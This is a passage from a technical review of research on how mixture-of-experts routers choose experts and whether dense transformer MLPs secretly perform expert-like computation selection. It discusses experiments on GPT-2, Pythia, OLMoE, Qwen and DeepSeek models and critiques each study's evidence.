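| By co-activation | trained router | 87.5 | 79.0 |
| By co-activation | input weights of one random member | 68.5 | 54.7 |
| Arbitrary | true activations | 87.3 | 80.0 |
| Arbitrary | trained router | 84.1 | 75.0 |
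| Arbitrary | input weights of one random member | 36.3 | 29.2 |

With the same number of neurons running, accuracy on MNLI ranges from 89.1% down to 36.3% (close to guessing), depending on which neurons run. These plain MLPs therefore perform computation selection.

The evidence that the neurons form experts is weaker. Arbitrary groups work almost as well as co-activation groups if the model picks them by their true activations, so most of the benefit comes from sparsity alone. The grouping matters most when the selection method is crude. For example, if the weights of one neuron represent a whole group of 32, accuracy is far higher when the 32 tend to fire together. So neurons do fire in groups to some extent. *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* (2023) reports that some groups specialise in a particular function, and that perturbing such a group significantly affects that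 function. The groups also stabilise early in pre-training, before the individual neurons do.

ReLU makes this kind of conversion easy because a neuron that is off contributes exactly zero, whereas a GELU neuron almost never does. Because BERT uses GELU, Zhang and colleagues replaced it with ReLU and briefly retrained the model before converting it, so their BERT result applies to a modified network.

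Later work applied the idea to models with explicit gates. In *ExpertWeaver*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA3-8B with only the half of the neurons whose gates responded most strongly to each token. Average benchmark scores fell from 75.2 to 72.9 for Qwen and from 72.8 to 68.2 for LLaMA. Standard pruning methods that permanently removed half of the weights caused larger drops, so choosing neurons separately for each token helps. They also found that some neurons are active on every kind of task, while others respond to groups of related tasks. Most of these specialised neurons are in the middle layers.

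### Fitting a mixture of experts to an MLP

Boix-Adsera (2025), in *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM*, proposed the more general hypothesis that a mixture of experts that runs few neurons per token can closely approximate the dense MLPs in trained transformers. This is a claim about what existing MLPs compute, and it does not follow from the good performance of models built with experts.

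To test the hypothesis, he took the middle MLP from each of three models. Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M have plain MLPs, and Gemma-3-270M has gated ones. He ran Wikipedia text through the earlier layers and collected about 4 million of the vectors that reach the chosen MLP. He then trained a new network, the student, to reproduce the MLP's output on these vectors. Unlike MoEfication, this method does not reuse the original neurons.

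The student had up to 100,000 experts of one neuron each. For each token, its router picked $k$ of them, and a shared expert with another $k$ neurons always ran, so $2k$ neurons were active. For comparison, Boix-Adsera trained ordinary dense MLPs with the same number of active neurons, then measured the share of the variance in the original output that each student failed to reproduce.

The mixture students did clearly better than the dense ones. In some cases on Pythia-410M and Gemma, they matched a dense student while using an eighth as many active neurons. The advantage almost vanished when Boix-Adsera replaced the real inputs with random Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance. The MLP was the same in both tests, so the approximation depends on some structure in real activations that their mean and covariance do not capture.

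The count of active neurons leaves out the computation needed to choose them. Pythia-70M's MLP has 2,048 neurons and needs about 2 million multiplications per token. A router that scores 100,000 experts needs about 13 million, even in the compressed form that Boix-Adsera used. The student is a much larger network than the original, and most of its computation goes into selection. The experiment shows that a few neurons are enough for each token if a separate router selects them, but it does not show that the original MLP works this way.

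*Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2025) provides independent support with a different kind of expert. The researchers approximated MLPs in GPT-2, two Pythia models and Llama-3.2-3B with a "mixture of decoders". All hidden neurons run for every token, and a router selects how their activations are used by picking a few of tens of thousands of linear maps to turn them into the output. At equal sparsity and a nearly equal number of parameters, these approximations preserved the models' predictions better than transcoders, which are wide MLPs trained to imitate a block with only a few active neurons.

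### Which inputs allow the approximation

Boix-Adsera's explanation for the contrast with Gaussian inputs is that real activations are sparse in a dictionary. This means that each activation is a combination of only $k$ directions from a large set $v_1, \dots, v_m$. The idea comes from research on sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few such directions. Real activations fit this description only approximately.

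His positive theorem concerns linear functions $f(x) = Ax$. It assumes that the inputs have length at most 1 and are sparse in a dictionary, and that any $k$ directions in the dictionary are nearly perpendicular, with $\gamma$ measuring the deviation from perpendicular. A mixture with $m$ single-neuron experts, $k$ of them active, can then compute $Ax$ with an error of at most $\gamma\lVert A\rVert$.

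The construction assigns one expert to each direction. With $\hat v_i$ as the unit vector along $v_i$, expert $i$ computes

$$E_i(x) = k\,A\,\hat v_i\,(\hat v_i \cdot x).$$

The router activates the $k$ experts whose directions make up $x$ and gives each a weight of $1/k$. Suppose $k = 2$ and $x = 0.6\,\hat v_1 + 0.8\,\hat v_2$, with the two directions exactly perpendicular. Expert 1 returns $1.2\,A\hat v_1$ and expert 2 returns $1.6\,A\hat v_2$. With the weights of $1/2$, these outputs add up to $0.6\,A\hat v_1 + 0.8\,A\hat v_2$, which equals $Ax$. Two neurons are enough, however many dimensions $x$ has. A dense MLP may need as many neurons as there are dimensions, because the same neurons must handle every input. Boix-Adsera extends the result to certain nonlinear polynomials.

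The negative theorem covers isotropic Gaussian inputs, which spread evenly in all $d$ directions. On these inputs, no mixture with equally weighted experts and fewer than $d/2$ active neurons can closely approximate the identity function $f(x) = x$, unless the number of possible expert combinations grows exponentially with $d$. Among inputs that activate the same experts, the output can depend on at most as many directions as there are active neurons, so everything in the remaining directions is lost. This loss matters unless those inputs lie in a thin, low-dimensional slice of the space, and a Gaussian distribution puts almost no probability on such a slice.

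The theorem proves impossibility only for the isotropic case. For Gaussian inputs with the covariance of real activations, the evidence is experimental.

These theorems also reveal a weakness in the hypothesis as a claim about routing. The identity function treats every token the same way, yet a mixture of experts can reproduce it on dictionary-sparse inputs. A successful approximation therefore does not show, on its own, that the MLP selects anything. The selection could come entirely from the inputs, if each token contains only a few directions and the MLP treats every direction the same way. One way to distinguish these two explanations would be to fit the same students to a purely linear map of the same activations and see how much of the advantage remains.

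### Eight neurons in GPT-2 Small

Balogh (2026), in *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, looked for routing among the neurons of GPT-2 Small. The model has 124 million parameters and 12 layers (numbered 0 to 11), with 3,072 GELU neurons in each MLP.

He fitted the best linear approximation to each MLP over 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. The distance between the approximation and the real output indicates how much nonlinear processing a token receives. He then compared how often each neuron in layer 11 was active (output above 0.1) on the most linear 25% of tokens and on the most nonlinear 5%.

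Seven neurons, which Balogh calls "consensus" neurons, were active on 74 to 99% of the most linear tokens but only 15 to 26% of the most nonlinear ones. Neuron 2123, which he calls the "exception handler", was active on 0.4% of the most linear tokens and 80.7% of the most nonlinear ones. It is active more often as fewer of the consensus neurons are active.

To test whether this pattern matters, he removed the layer-11 MLP for tokens at each level of consensus and measured the change in perplexity. Perplexity is lower when the model predicts the next token better.

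| Consensus neurons active | Share of tokens | Neuron 2123 active | Perplexity with the MLP | Without it | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 94.7% | 5.4 | 7.7 | 43.3% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 56.5% | 12.2 | 16.1 | 31.6% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 10.3% | 19.5 | 23.3 | 19.1% |
| 6 | 29.2% | 1.4% | 49.3 | 56.5 | 14.7% |
| 7 | 25.9% | 0.5% | 39.5 | 43.5 | 10.1% |

Removing all 3,072 MLP neurons raised perplexity by 43.3% when all seven neurons were silent, about four times the 10.1% increase when all seven were active. But removing neuron 2123 alone changed perplexity by less than 0.1% at every level, and forcing it on had no measurable effect. Balogh concludes that the neuron is "diagnostic, not causal". It indicates which tokens need the MLP but does not route them, and there is no second path to route them to because every neuron runs for every token.

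Balogh describes the routing as binary because the on-off states of eight neurons from this layer predicted whether a token was among the most nonlinear quarter about as well as their exact activations did (79.2% versus 78.8% accuracy). But always answering "no" would be right 75% of the time. The exact activations improved on that by only 3.8 percentage points, so there was little accuracy to lose by reducing them to on-off states.

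### Is this only a new name for on-off neurons?

An obvious objection is that "binary routing" merely renames the on-off behaviour of any ReLU-like unit, which GELU neurons largely share.

Balogh raises this objection and replies that the activation function cannot explain which neurons are active together. Neuron 2123 is active on 11.3% of tokens, and neuron 2, one of the seven, on 78.3%. If they were independent, they would both be active on about 44,200 of the 500,000 tokens. They are both active on 18,259, which is 59% fewer, so training must have produced the relation between them.

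He also reports that neuron 2123 is 93 to 98% "mutually exclusive" with each of the seven, meaning that when at least one of the pair is active, usually only one is. But two independent neurons with the same activity rates would already reach about 89%, because neuron 2123 is rarely active.

Two controls test the pattern as a whole. In the first, Balogh compared the real set of neurons with 1,000 random sets, each made up of seven frequently active neurons and one rarely active one. In the real set, the activity of neuron 2123 falls by 94.3 percentage points between no consensus and full consensus. The largest fall in any random set was 53.5 points. For the real set, the MLP's output is 2.77 times as large without consensus as with it, and only 10 random sets had a higher ratio. On mutual exclusivity, 220 random sets did better than the real one, which confirms that this measure mostly reflects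 how often the neurons are active.

The other control repeated the analysis in a GPT-2 Small with untrained weights. There, neuron 2123 was active on about 78% of tokens at every consensus level, and the size of the output did not vary with consensus.

The controls show that the pattern is learned and unusual, but the random sets are a weak comparison. Balogh chose the eight neurons from 3,072 because their activity differed most between linear and nonlinear tokens, so a strong opposition between neuron 2123 and the other seven was already likely. A stricter control would use comparison sets found by an equally thorough search.

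His reply therefore only partly answers the objection. Co-activation shows that the neurons have learned related roles, but two neurons that detect opposite properties of a token would also avoid firing together, even if neither routed anything. MoEfication provides causal evidence of selection in T5, but the one neuron that Balogh tested individually in GPT-2 Small turned out not to matter.

### Reading the layer neuron by neuron

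Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, goes on to interpret individual neurons of the same layer. He assigns roles to 27 of them and describes the other 3,040 or so as not individually readable. Besides the seven consensus neurons, the 27 comprise three groups that he associates with the exception path:

| Group | Proposed role | Change in perplexity when removed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 "Core" neurons, including 2123 | push the prediction toward common words such as "the" and "and" | +0.2% |
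| 10 "Differentiators" | suppress wrong candidates | +1.3% |
| 5 "Specialists" | detect paragraph and clause boundaries | −0.3% |
| All 20 together | | +2.1% |

Removing the whole MLP worsens performance by 16.9% on average, so the neurons with readable roles account for a small part of what the layer does. Balogh presents the 27 neurons as a readable "routing program", but says the program describes activity patterns rather than a literal causal mechanism.

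He also finds that the MLP raises the average probability of the correct next token when up to four consensus neurons are active, and slightly lowers it when five or more are. He takes this to mean that the MLP does harm at high consensus. Yet removing it at full consensus raises perplexity by 10.1%, so whether the MLP is harmful at high consensus depends on the measure. The two measures can differ because perplexity depends on the logarithm of the probability and heavily penalises confident mistakes. Suppose the MLP changes the probabilities of two correct tokens from 0.90 and 0.001 to 0.85 and 0.01. The average probability falls, but perplexity improves by a factor of about three.

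An earlier study suggests why the layer might trade confidence for safety. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) identified six "entropy neurons" in the same MLP. Four of them (2123, 2910, 584 and 2378) also belong to Balogh's exception groups.

Entropy neurons write mostly in directions that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero. They change the length of the residual stream without favouring any particular word, and the final layer normalisation then rescales all logits together. If two logits of 4 and 2 shrink to 2 and 1, the probabilities change from 0.88 and 0.12 to 0.73 and 0.27, so the model is less confident but the ranking stays the same. In GPT-2 Small, about 80% of these neurons' effect came through the normalisation.

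This account could explain a puzzle in Balogh's results. The five Core neurons supply 54% of the size of the MLP's output on exception tokens, yet removing them barely affects perplexity. Much of their output may lie in directions with little direct effect on the logits. The result also means that a large MLP output is not good evidence of much useful computation.

Stolfo and colleagues also found that neuron 2123's activation on repeated text dropped substantially when they forced one induction head to attend only to the first token. So the neuron responds to information that attention has brought to its position, and at least part of its role may be to adjust confidence, which is different from choosing a computation.

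### One small model and one author

Balogh is the sole author of both papers. They study GPT-2 Small, an ungated model from 2019, but conflict on basic facts about the layer. In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, neuron 2123 exceeds the threshold of 0.1 on 11.3% of tokens. In *Darkness Visible*, it does so on 70.9%, and the rate is 11.3% only at a threshold of 1.0. The later paper also counts activations below −0.1, but it reports many activations near 0.3, which is inconsistent with the earlier figures. The earlier paper finds a consensus structure in six of the twelve layers, while the later one finds comparable structure only in the last.

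The pattern did not reappear cleanly in GPT-2 Medium or GPT-2 Large. This is weaker evidence against the pattern than it seems, because Balogh looked at neurons with the same index numbers as in GPT-2 Small, and those numbers don't correspond between models. In GPT-2 Medium, he also looked at layer 11 of 24, although *Darkness Visible* predicts the structure in a model's last layer.

A small MLP might also switch sharply because it has too few neurons for anything smoother. Balogh calls this the most important alternative explanation. If it is correct, the pattern would fade in wider models, with or without gates. A new search for such neurons in the final layers of larger models could test this.

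## What decides which experts a token is sent to?

In a mixture of experts, the selection of experts is explicit, whereas researchers who looked for experts inside ordinary MLPs had to train their own routers or infer the selection from neuron activity. Because the router is linear, each of its scores is exactly the sum of contributions from earlier parts of the model.

### The router's score as a sum

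We number the layers from 0. When the router in layer $\ell$ scores a token, the residual stream at that position is the sum of the token's embedding $h_0$, the outputs $a_0, \dots, a_\ell$ of the attention blocks up to and including layer $\ell$, and the outputs $m_0, \dots, m_{\ell-1}$ of the earlier MLP or MoE blocks.

The usual normalisation step divides this vector by its root mean square $\rho$ and multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale $\gamma$. The router has one weight vector $g_n$ for each expert $n$. If we fold the scale into the weights by writing $\tilde g_n = \gamma \odot g_n$, the expert's score is

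$$s_n = \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\tilde g_n \cdot h_0 + \sum_{c=0}^{\ell} \tilde g_n \cdot a_c + \sum_{c=0}^{\ell-1} \tilde g_n \cdot m_c\right).$$

Each term is one component's direct contribution to the score. All terms have the same factor $1/\rho$, so for any given token they add up exactly to the score.

The attention terms split further, by head and by source position. For one head, the contribution is

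$$\frac{1}{\rho}\sum_{p \le t} A_{t,p}\; \tilde g_n \cdot W_O v_p .$$

This formula gives the direct influence of an earlier token at position $p$ on the choice of expert at position $t$. The MoE terms split the same way, into one term for each expert that ran.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs*, use this decomposition to measure how much each component influences routing. The size of a contribution is not a good measure, because a component that adds the same amount to every expert's score leaves the ranking unchanged. They therefore use the variance of a component's contributions across the experts. In this invented example, one of three experts runs:

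| Source | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Attention | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Earlier MoE blocks | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.67 |
| Total | 6.2 | 5.6 | 4.1 | 0.78 |

Attention makes the largest contribution but doesn't affect which expert is chosen. Without the earlier MoE blocks, expert 2 would run instead of expert 1.

Variance is also an imperfect measure. It includes differences between experts that had no chance of being selected, and two components can each have high variance while their contributions cancel out.

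### Earlier experts usually contribute more than attention

Li, Zhang and colleagues applied the method to OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral-8x7B, which have 16 to 48 layers and 8 to 128 experts per layer. The inputs were the first 32 tokens of several thousand web texts. They report the first token separately because its scores follow a very different pattern.

The embedding strongly influences routing in the first two MoE layers, but its influence then falls quickly. An attention block mainly influences the routers in its own layer and the next few layers. The outputs of earlier MoE blocks usually have higher variance than those of attention blocks, and some continue to influence routing through most of the network.

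The main exception is at the bottom of the network. In OLMoE, attention outputs matter more than MoE outputs for the routers in layers 0 to 3. This is inevitable in layer 0, since no MoE block comes before it. Embeddings and attention can also matter more than MoE outputs in some of the top layers. The pattern in OLMoE was nearly the same on text from a mathematical reasoning dataset.

A few experts account for much of the long-range influence. In OLMoE, expert 9 in layer 1 and expert 14 in layer 4 have an unusually strong effect on routers many layers later. To check that high variance corresponds to real changes in routing, Li, Zhang and colleagues zeroed the contribution of each layer 1 expert to later scores, one expert at a time, and measured how many places the selected experts moved in the ranking. Expert 9 had by far the largest effect in layers 5, 10 and 15, and the other layer 1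 experts had little. Across all the layer 1 experts, variance and movement in the ranking had a rank correlation of 0.58 to 0.71, so variance is a reasonable but imprecise guide to influence.

Li, Zhang and colleagues suggest that MoE outputs influence routing more than attention outputs do because they are larger and because each expert writes in characteristic directions, while attention mostly mixes existing signals. Size cannot be the whole explanation, because they also found components with large outputs but little influence on routing. One was a DeepSeek expert known for its extreme outputs, which ranked only 55th by variance in the next layer.

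The short inputs may also favour the MoE blocks over attention, which can draw on little context in a 32-token input. Routing in the middle of a long document could depend more on attention.

### Suppressing an attention head

In *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) reach a seemingly opposite conclusion, that attention heads guide the selection of experts. They studied factual prompts such as "The capital of Canada is the city of", mainly in Qwen1.5-MoE, which uses four routed experts per token plus shared experts.

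Suppressing one attention head, number 12 in layer 19, reduced the average gating probability of the top four experts by 54% and the model's mean reciprocal rank (MRR) by 29%. MRR is the average of one divided by the rank of the correct answer, so a correct answer in second place counts as 0.5. Forcing expert 59 in layer 20 to run regardless of its score raised MRR from 71% to 85% of its original value, recovering about half of the loss.

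This intervention shows that one head can have a large effect on routing. The causal tests include no comparison with an arbitrary head or with an earlier MoE block, so they don't establish how unusual that head is. A lower gating probability also does not necessarily change which experts are selected, because the same four can remain the top four with a smaller share of the total probability.

Li, Wang and colleagues also used integrated gradients, a method that assigns credit for an output by adding up gradients as the input changes from a neutral baseline to its actual value. On average, they could trace 28% of the attribution for expert activations to specific attention heads. This figure may be unreliable, because their example route goes from a head in layer 22 to an expert in layer 21. Information cannot flow from a later layer to an earlier one within a forward pass, so either the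 label is wrong or the method is not measuring a causal path. Even if the figure is correct, most of the attribution would come from other sources.

In *Multi-Head Attention as a Source of Catastrophic Forgetting in MoE Transformers*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied what attention heads supply to the router. They trained linear classifiers on the vector that the router receives after attention, using Qwen3-0.6B and an MoE version of it. The classifiers recovered the text's domain and stance, and the token's frequency and position, all well above chance. When the researchers removed single heads, they found that each of these features depended mostly on a small group of heads, and that the groups differed between features.

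The router receives all of these features in one vector and adds up their effects. If a legal text raises an expert's score by 2 and a rare word raises it by 1, a rare word in a legal text raises it by 3. The router cannot score that combination separately, but an earlier MLP or MoE block is nonlinear, so it can detect the combination and write it to the residual stream as a new direction that the router can then score. This may be one reason MoE outputs influence later routers so much, though neither team tested it.

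### Why the two results are compatible

The score decomposition measures only direct contributions, while head suppression also captures indirect effects. Suppose a head copies the subject of a sentence to the current position, an MoE block turns this into a strong signal for "country", and a later router responds to that signal. In the decomposition, the signal counts as the MoE block's contribution because that block wrote it. Suppressing the head also removes the signal, so the resulting change in routing counts as the head's effect.

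The prompts "Paris is in" and "Madrid is in" show how much the two measures can differ. Both prompts end in the same token, so any difference between their routes at the last position depends on attention, even if the later scores differ only through terms that MoE blocks added.

Li, Zhang and colleagues observed the same divergence between two experts in OLMoE. When they removed only the direct contribution of expert 9 in layer 1 to later routing scores and kept all MoE outputs fixed, the long-range influence of layer 1 disappeared. When they instead set the expert's output to zero and let the model run on, the influence of layer 4 disappeared too. They conclude that expert 9 activates expert 14 in layer 4 and that the two then affect later routing together, an indirect effect that the first test misses.

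The results are compatible. Earlier MoE blocks write most of the signal that the routers use, at least on short web texts, and attention supplies the contextual information that much of that signal depends on. It is unknown whether attention or the earlier MoE blocks have the larger total effect. To find out, researchers could suppress attention heads and MoE outputs in the same model on the same prompts, let the effects spread through the later layers, and count the changes in selected experts.

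### The part of the stream a router cannot use

A router with $N$ experts computes $N$ scores, so its choice can depend on at most $N$ directions of the stream. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, use this fact to split the stream in two. Let $R$ be the router's matrix, with one row per expert. A singular value decomposition of $R$ gives a set of perpendicular directions $V$ that span its rows, and the split is

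$$h^{\mathrm{vis}} = VV^\top h, \qquad h^{\mathrm{blind}} = h - h^{\mathrm{vis}}, \qquad R\,h^{\mathrm{blind}} = 0.$$

They call the part of the residual stream that affects the router's scores "control" and the rest "content". Suppose the stream has three dimensions and the two experts have router weights (1,0,0) and (0,1,0). For the vector (2,1,7), the control part is (2,1,0) and the content part is (0,0,7). The scores are 2 and 1, and they stay the same if the 7 becomes 700. The selected expert still receives the whole vector, so the content affects what the expert computes but not which expert runs.

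A larger content part raises $\rho$, so normalisation shrinks all the scores together. In a router without bias terms, this leaves the ranking unchanged but makes the weights of the selected experts more equal.

Ye and colleagues examined six models, with 32 to 128 experts per layer. The control part covers at most 1.1% of the stream's dimensions in GPT-OSS-20B and 6.3% in Qwen3-30B-A3B. They trained classifiers to predict a token's highest-scoring expert from each part:

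| Input to the classifier | Expert in the same layer | Expert in the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| Control part | about 99% | about 35% |
| Content part | about 67% | about 65–75% |

The 99% is expected, since the control part contains everything that the scores depend on. The content part has no effect on the choice in its own layer, but it still predicts that choice correctly 67% of the time. This shows that a feature can predict the route without causing it, in this case because the two parts are correlated.

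Ye and colleagues interpret the right-hand column to mean that experts transform the current layer's content into the control signal for the next layer. The content part changes little between adjacent layers (its cosine similarity is mostly 0.75 to 0.90), while the control part changes much more.

The prediction rates are weaker evidence for a hand-off than they appear. The next router has its own matrix and uses different directions, so much of the information it uses may already lie in the current layer's content part, without any expert having to transform it. The content part also has far more dimensions than the control part, which gives its classifier more features to use. Comparing the control part with random subspaces of the same size would show how much of the gap in prediction rates comes from this difference in dimensions.

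The same study finds that routers put their largest weights on the dimensions where the stream has the largest values, with an average correlation of about 0.6. A classifier that used only the 2% of dimensions with the largest values predicted the top expert 31 to 78% of the time in the layers reported, compared with 1 to 6% for a random 2%. In OLMoE, 40 values are enough to predict the top expert out of 64 about half the time. This could help explain how a single expert with a very large output can affect routing many layers later.

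Language, token identity and position are mostly in the content part, especially in the middle layers, and are more available to the routers near the first and last layers. Li, Zhang and colleagues used another method and found a similar decline in the direct influence of the token embedding, which drops quickly after the first layers. Routing by the word itself therefore seems to happen mainly in the early layers, although the small size of the control part may exaggerate the effect here as well.

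### Does the structure come from the router or the representation?

If experts specialise, it is natural to credit the router with having sorted the tokens. But a linear router can only separate tokens that the earlier layers have already made different. For two normalised vectors $x$ and $x'$, the scores of expert $n$ differ by

$$|g_n \cdot (x - x')| \le \lVert g_n \rVert\, \lVert x - x' \rVert.$$

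If the router's weight vectors have length 1 and two tokens' input vectors are 0.1 apart, each expert's score differs by at most 0.1 between the tokens. The gap between any two experts' scores then differs by at most 0.2. If one token's lowest-scoring selected expert leads its highest-scoring rejected expert by more than 0.2, both tokens go to the same experts.

*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) uses this kind of geometry to argue that routing reflects how the model arranges its hidden states, which need not match human categories. On this view, experts do specialise, and this is useful because it keeps them from becoming copies of one another. But there is no reason to expect tokens from the same subject area to have similar hidden states or receive similar scores unless a training objective encourages it.

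Nandakumar and colleagues' training experiments support this last point. In their theoretical construction, the router has zero weight on the coordinates that hold the subject, so "Paris is in" and "Madrid is in" go to the same expert. In Ye and colleagues' terms, the sentence pattern is control and the subject is content.

Trained models did not develop this arrangement without explicit supervision. Nandakumar and colleagues trained one-layer MoE transformers on sentences built from WikiData5M, a database of facts, treating each type of relation as a separate task. With the ordinary prediction loss, tokens from each task were spread over many experts, and adding a loss that encourages balanced use of the experts did not change this. Clear task experts appeared only with a third loss that trained the router to use a specified expert for each task. Accuracy was similar in all three cases,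 so the ordinary loss did little to favor separate experts for each task.

Swapping the routers of two models is a more direct way to separate the router's effect from the representation's. Ma, Eitzinger and colleagues (2026) did this with DeepSeek-V2-Lite and DeepSeek-MoE-16B in *Diagnosing Overhead in Dispatch Operations*. Both models have 64 routed experts per layer, select six for each token and use the same balancing method. DeepSeek-V2-Lite uses multi-head latent attention, which compresses keys and values, while DeepSeek-MoE-16B uses standard multi-head attention.

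They used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly the tokens were distributed over the GPUs that held the experts. The coefficient is 0 if every GPU receives the same number of tokens and approaches 1 if a single GPU receives them all.

| Model that produces the hidden states | With its own router | With the other model's router |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.335 | 0.343 |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 0.275 | 0.263 |

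The values barely moved, so the imbalance depends on the hidden states. They would have changed places if the router determined the imbalance. Ma and colleagues also cite Fan and colleagues, who found that a frozen router with random weights performed about as well as a trained one.

The swap does not show that the two routers send tokens to the same experts, because two routers can produce equally uneven loads while routing every token differently. If one sends 60, 20, 10 and 10 tokens to four GPUs and the other sends 10, 10, 20 and 60, the Gini coefficient is the same.

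The swap also does not establish Ma and colleagues' conclusion that attention causes the difference, because the two models were trained separately and so have different embeddings and experts as well. When the team trained five architectures from random weights on Wikipedia text, all five ended with low imbalance (0.047 to 0.094), and the gap between the released models did not appear. The type of attention may matter over a full pretraining run, but it does not produce the gap by itself.

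Two of their other tests show that the hidden states depend on both word identity and context. In one, they replaced each token in real text with another by a fixed scheme, which kept the pattern of repetition but gave the model the wrong embeddings. The imbalance rose from 0.105 to 0.324 in DeepSeek-MoE-16B and from 0.245 to 0.338 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. In the other, they kept the real tokens but shuffled their order. This made the loads at least as uneven as random tokens did in all five models.

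### Giving the router attention weights

A standard router has access to the information attention has brought to a position, but no direct access to where that information came from. The attention output is a weighted sum of value vectors, and many different sets of weights can give the same sum. For example, if two earlier tokens have the same value vector, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 produce the same output as 0.1 and 0.9.

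Kosmopoulou, Tsetsilas and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-Aware Routing*, tested whether this missing information would help. They gave the router a second input, a window $w$ with the current token's attention weights on the last $M$ tokens, averaged over heads. In its simplest form, the new vector of expert scores is

$$s = (1-\alpha) \odot W_r h + \alpha \odot A^\top w.$$

The first term contains the ordinary scores, and the second contains scores computed from the attention weights. A learned gate $\alpha$, with a value between 0 and 1 for each expert, sets how much each term counts. A fuller version adds the frequency spectrum of the window.

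They froze the rest of the model and trained only the routing parameters, and the comparison model received the same training without the new input. With the new input in layers 9 to 15, OLMoE's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 52.0% to 55.4%. Qwen1.5-MoE gained 1.9 points, but the spread between training runs was almost as large. Results on general knowledge, coding and instruction following stayed about the same.

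A test of window sizes makes it less likely that the extra parameters would have helped without useful information in the attention weights. With the new input in every layer of OLMoE, a window of 10 tokens gave no improvement, 20 tokens gave 2.1 points, and 512 tokens, which needs the most parameters, gave only 1.0. Shuffling the attention weights in the window would have tested this more directly.

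The gain shows that the ordinary router input leaves out information useful for choosing experts, or makes it hard to extract. Placement also matters, since accuracy on the general knowledge test MMLU fell by about 2 points when the new input was used in all layers, mostly in fact-heavy subjects such as biology and history.

This design relaxes the rule that a router uses only the current residual vector. Attention still compares positions, and the router receives the resulting attention weights.

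### When tokens compete for experts

In ordinary top-$k$ routing, each token is sent to the $k$ experts with the highest router scores for that token, and tokens do not affect one another's selection within the MoE layer. When an expert can take only a limited number of tokens, one token can affect where another is sent.

One common limit is a capacity factor. If a batch has $T$ tokens and each selects $k$ of $N$ experts, the average expert receives $kT/N$ tokens. With a capacity factor $c$, an expert accepts at most

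$$C = c\,\frac{kT}{N}$$

tokens. For 8 tokens, 4 experts, $k = 1$ and $c = 1$, each expert has two places. If three tokens have the same favourite, one of them loses it. In a simple implementation, that token receives no expert output in this layer, and its stream continues unchanged.

A limit on how many tokens an expert can process can give "in" different outputs in "Paris is in" and "Madrid is in", even without attention. Suppose the router picks an expert for "in" that has one place left, and places go to tokens in order. "in" loses the expert if "Paris" takes that place, but keeps it if the first token is "Madrid" and goes to a different expert.

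In expert-choice routing, tokens compete for places in each expert, and the expert selects those with the highest scores. If an expert has two places and the four tokens in "the old bridge collapsed" have scores of 0.5, 2, 3 and 1, it selects "old" and "bridge". If the last word were "burned" instead, with a score of 2.5, it would take the place of "old".

In this example, a later word changes how the model processes an earlier one. A model that writes from left to right cannot reproduce this, because the later word does not exist yet when it processes the earlier one. A batch can also contain unrelated texts, so a token may lose its place to one from someone else's document.

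Routers keep sending tokens to a crowded expert unless its load is capped. When Ma and colleagues spread the experts over different numbers of GPUs, up to 32, the ratio of the busiest expert's load to the average load changed by at most 5% in each model. Using more GPUs changes where the computation runs and how long it takes, but not which experts the routers choose.

Training involves a slower form of competition. The balancing loss that Nandakumar and colleagues used is

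$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LB}} = N \sum_{n=1}^{N} P_n F_n,$$

where $P_n$ is the average probability that the router gives expert $n$ and $F_n$ is the share of tokens that the expert receives. With four equally used experts, the loss is 1. If one expert gets every token with probability 1, the loss is 4. Popular experts therefore become less likely choices as training continues, and some models also adjust a bias for each expert according to its past load. A token's route can thus depend on how crowded an expert was during training. Once the weights and biases are fixed, the effect is the same for every text, and it carries no information from one token of a prompt to another.

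## Does the choice of expert change what the model does?

A router's choices matter only if its experts are not interchangeable. Researchers make three claims about this, and each requires a different kind of evidence.

The weakest claim is that a route *correlates* with a behaviour, for example that the model uses certain experts more often when it writes code. Counting how often each expert is selected is enough to support this. A stronger claim is that the route *carries information* about the behaviour, which a simple classifier, called a probe, can read from the router's scores on text it was not trained on. The *causal* claim is that changing the route changes the behaviour. Supporting it requires changing the route and comparing the effect with that of equally large changes to arbitrary experts, because almost any disturbance of a trained network has some effect.

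The router is linear, so anything a linear probe finds in its scores was already in the normalised residual stream and may be a by-product of processing elsewhere.

### Reading reasoning from router scores

In *Routes of Reasoning*, Wang, Fayyaz and Peng (2026) tested how much information about reasoning the scores carry. They collected 330 solutions to mathematics problems from Qwen3-30B-A3B and cut them into 78,955 sentences or clauses. They had another language model, GPT-5.5, label each piece with one of six behaviours: planning, execution (deriving a new result), restatement, recalling a fact, reflection or conclusion. They then trained linear probes to predict the label from a single token.

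The table gives macro-F1, an accuracy measure that counts rare behaviours as much as common ones. A perfect probe scores 1, and always guessing the most common behaviour scores 0.096.

| What the probe reads | Numbers per token | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Router scores, one layer | 128 | 0.608 |
| Residual stream, one layer | 2,048 | 0.658 |
| Router scores, nine layers | 1,152 | 0.659 |
| Residual stream, same nine layers, compressed | 1,152 | 0.657 |

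The last row shows that using nine layers does not by itself explain why the router scores caught up. It also shows that a general-purpose compression of the stream, which ignores the experts, preserves the behaviour equally well, so the router is a convenient place to read the behaviour but has no special advantage.

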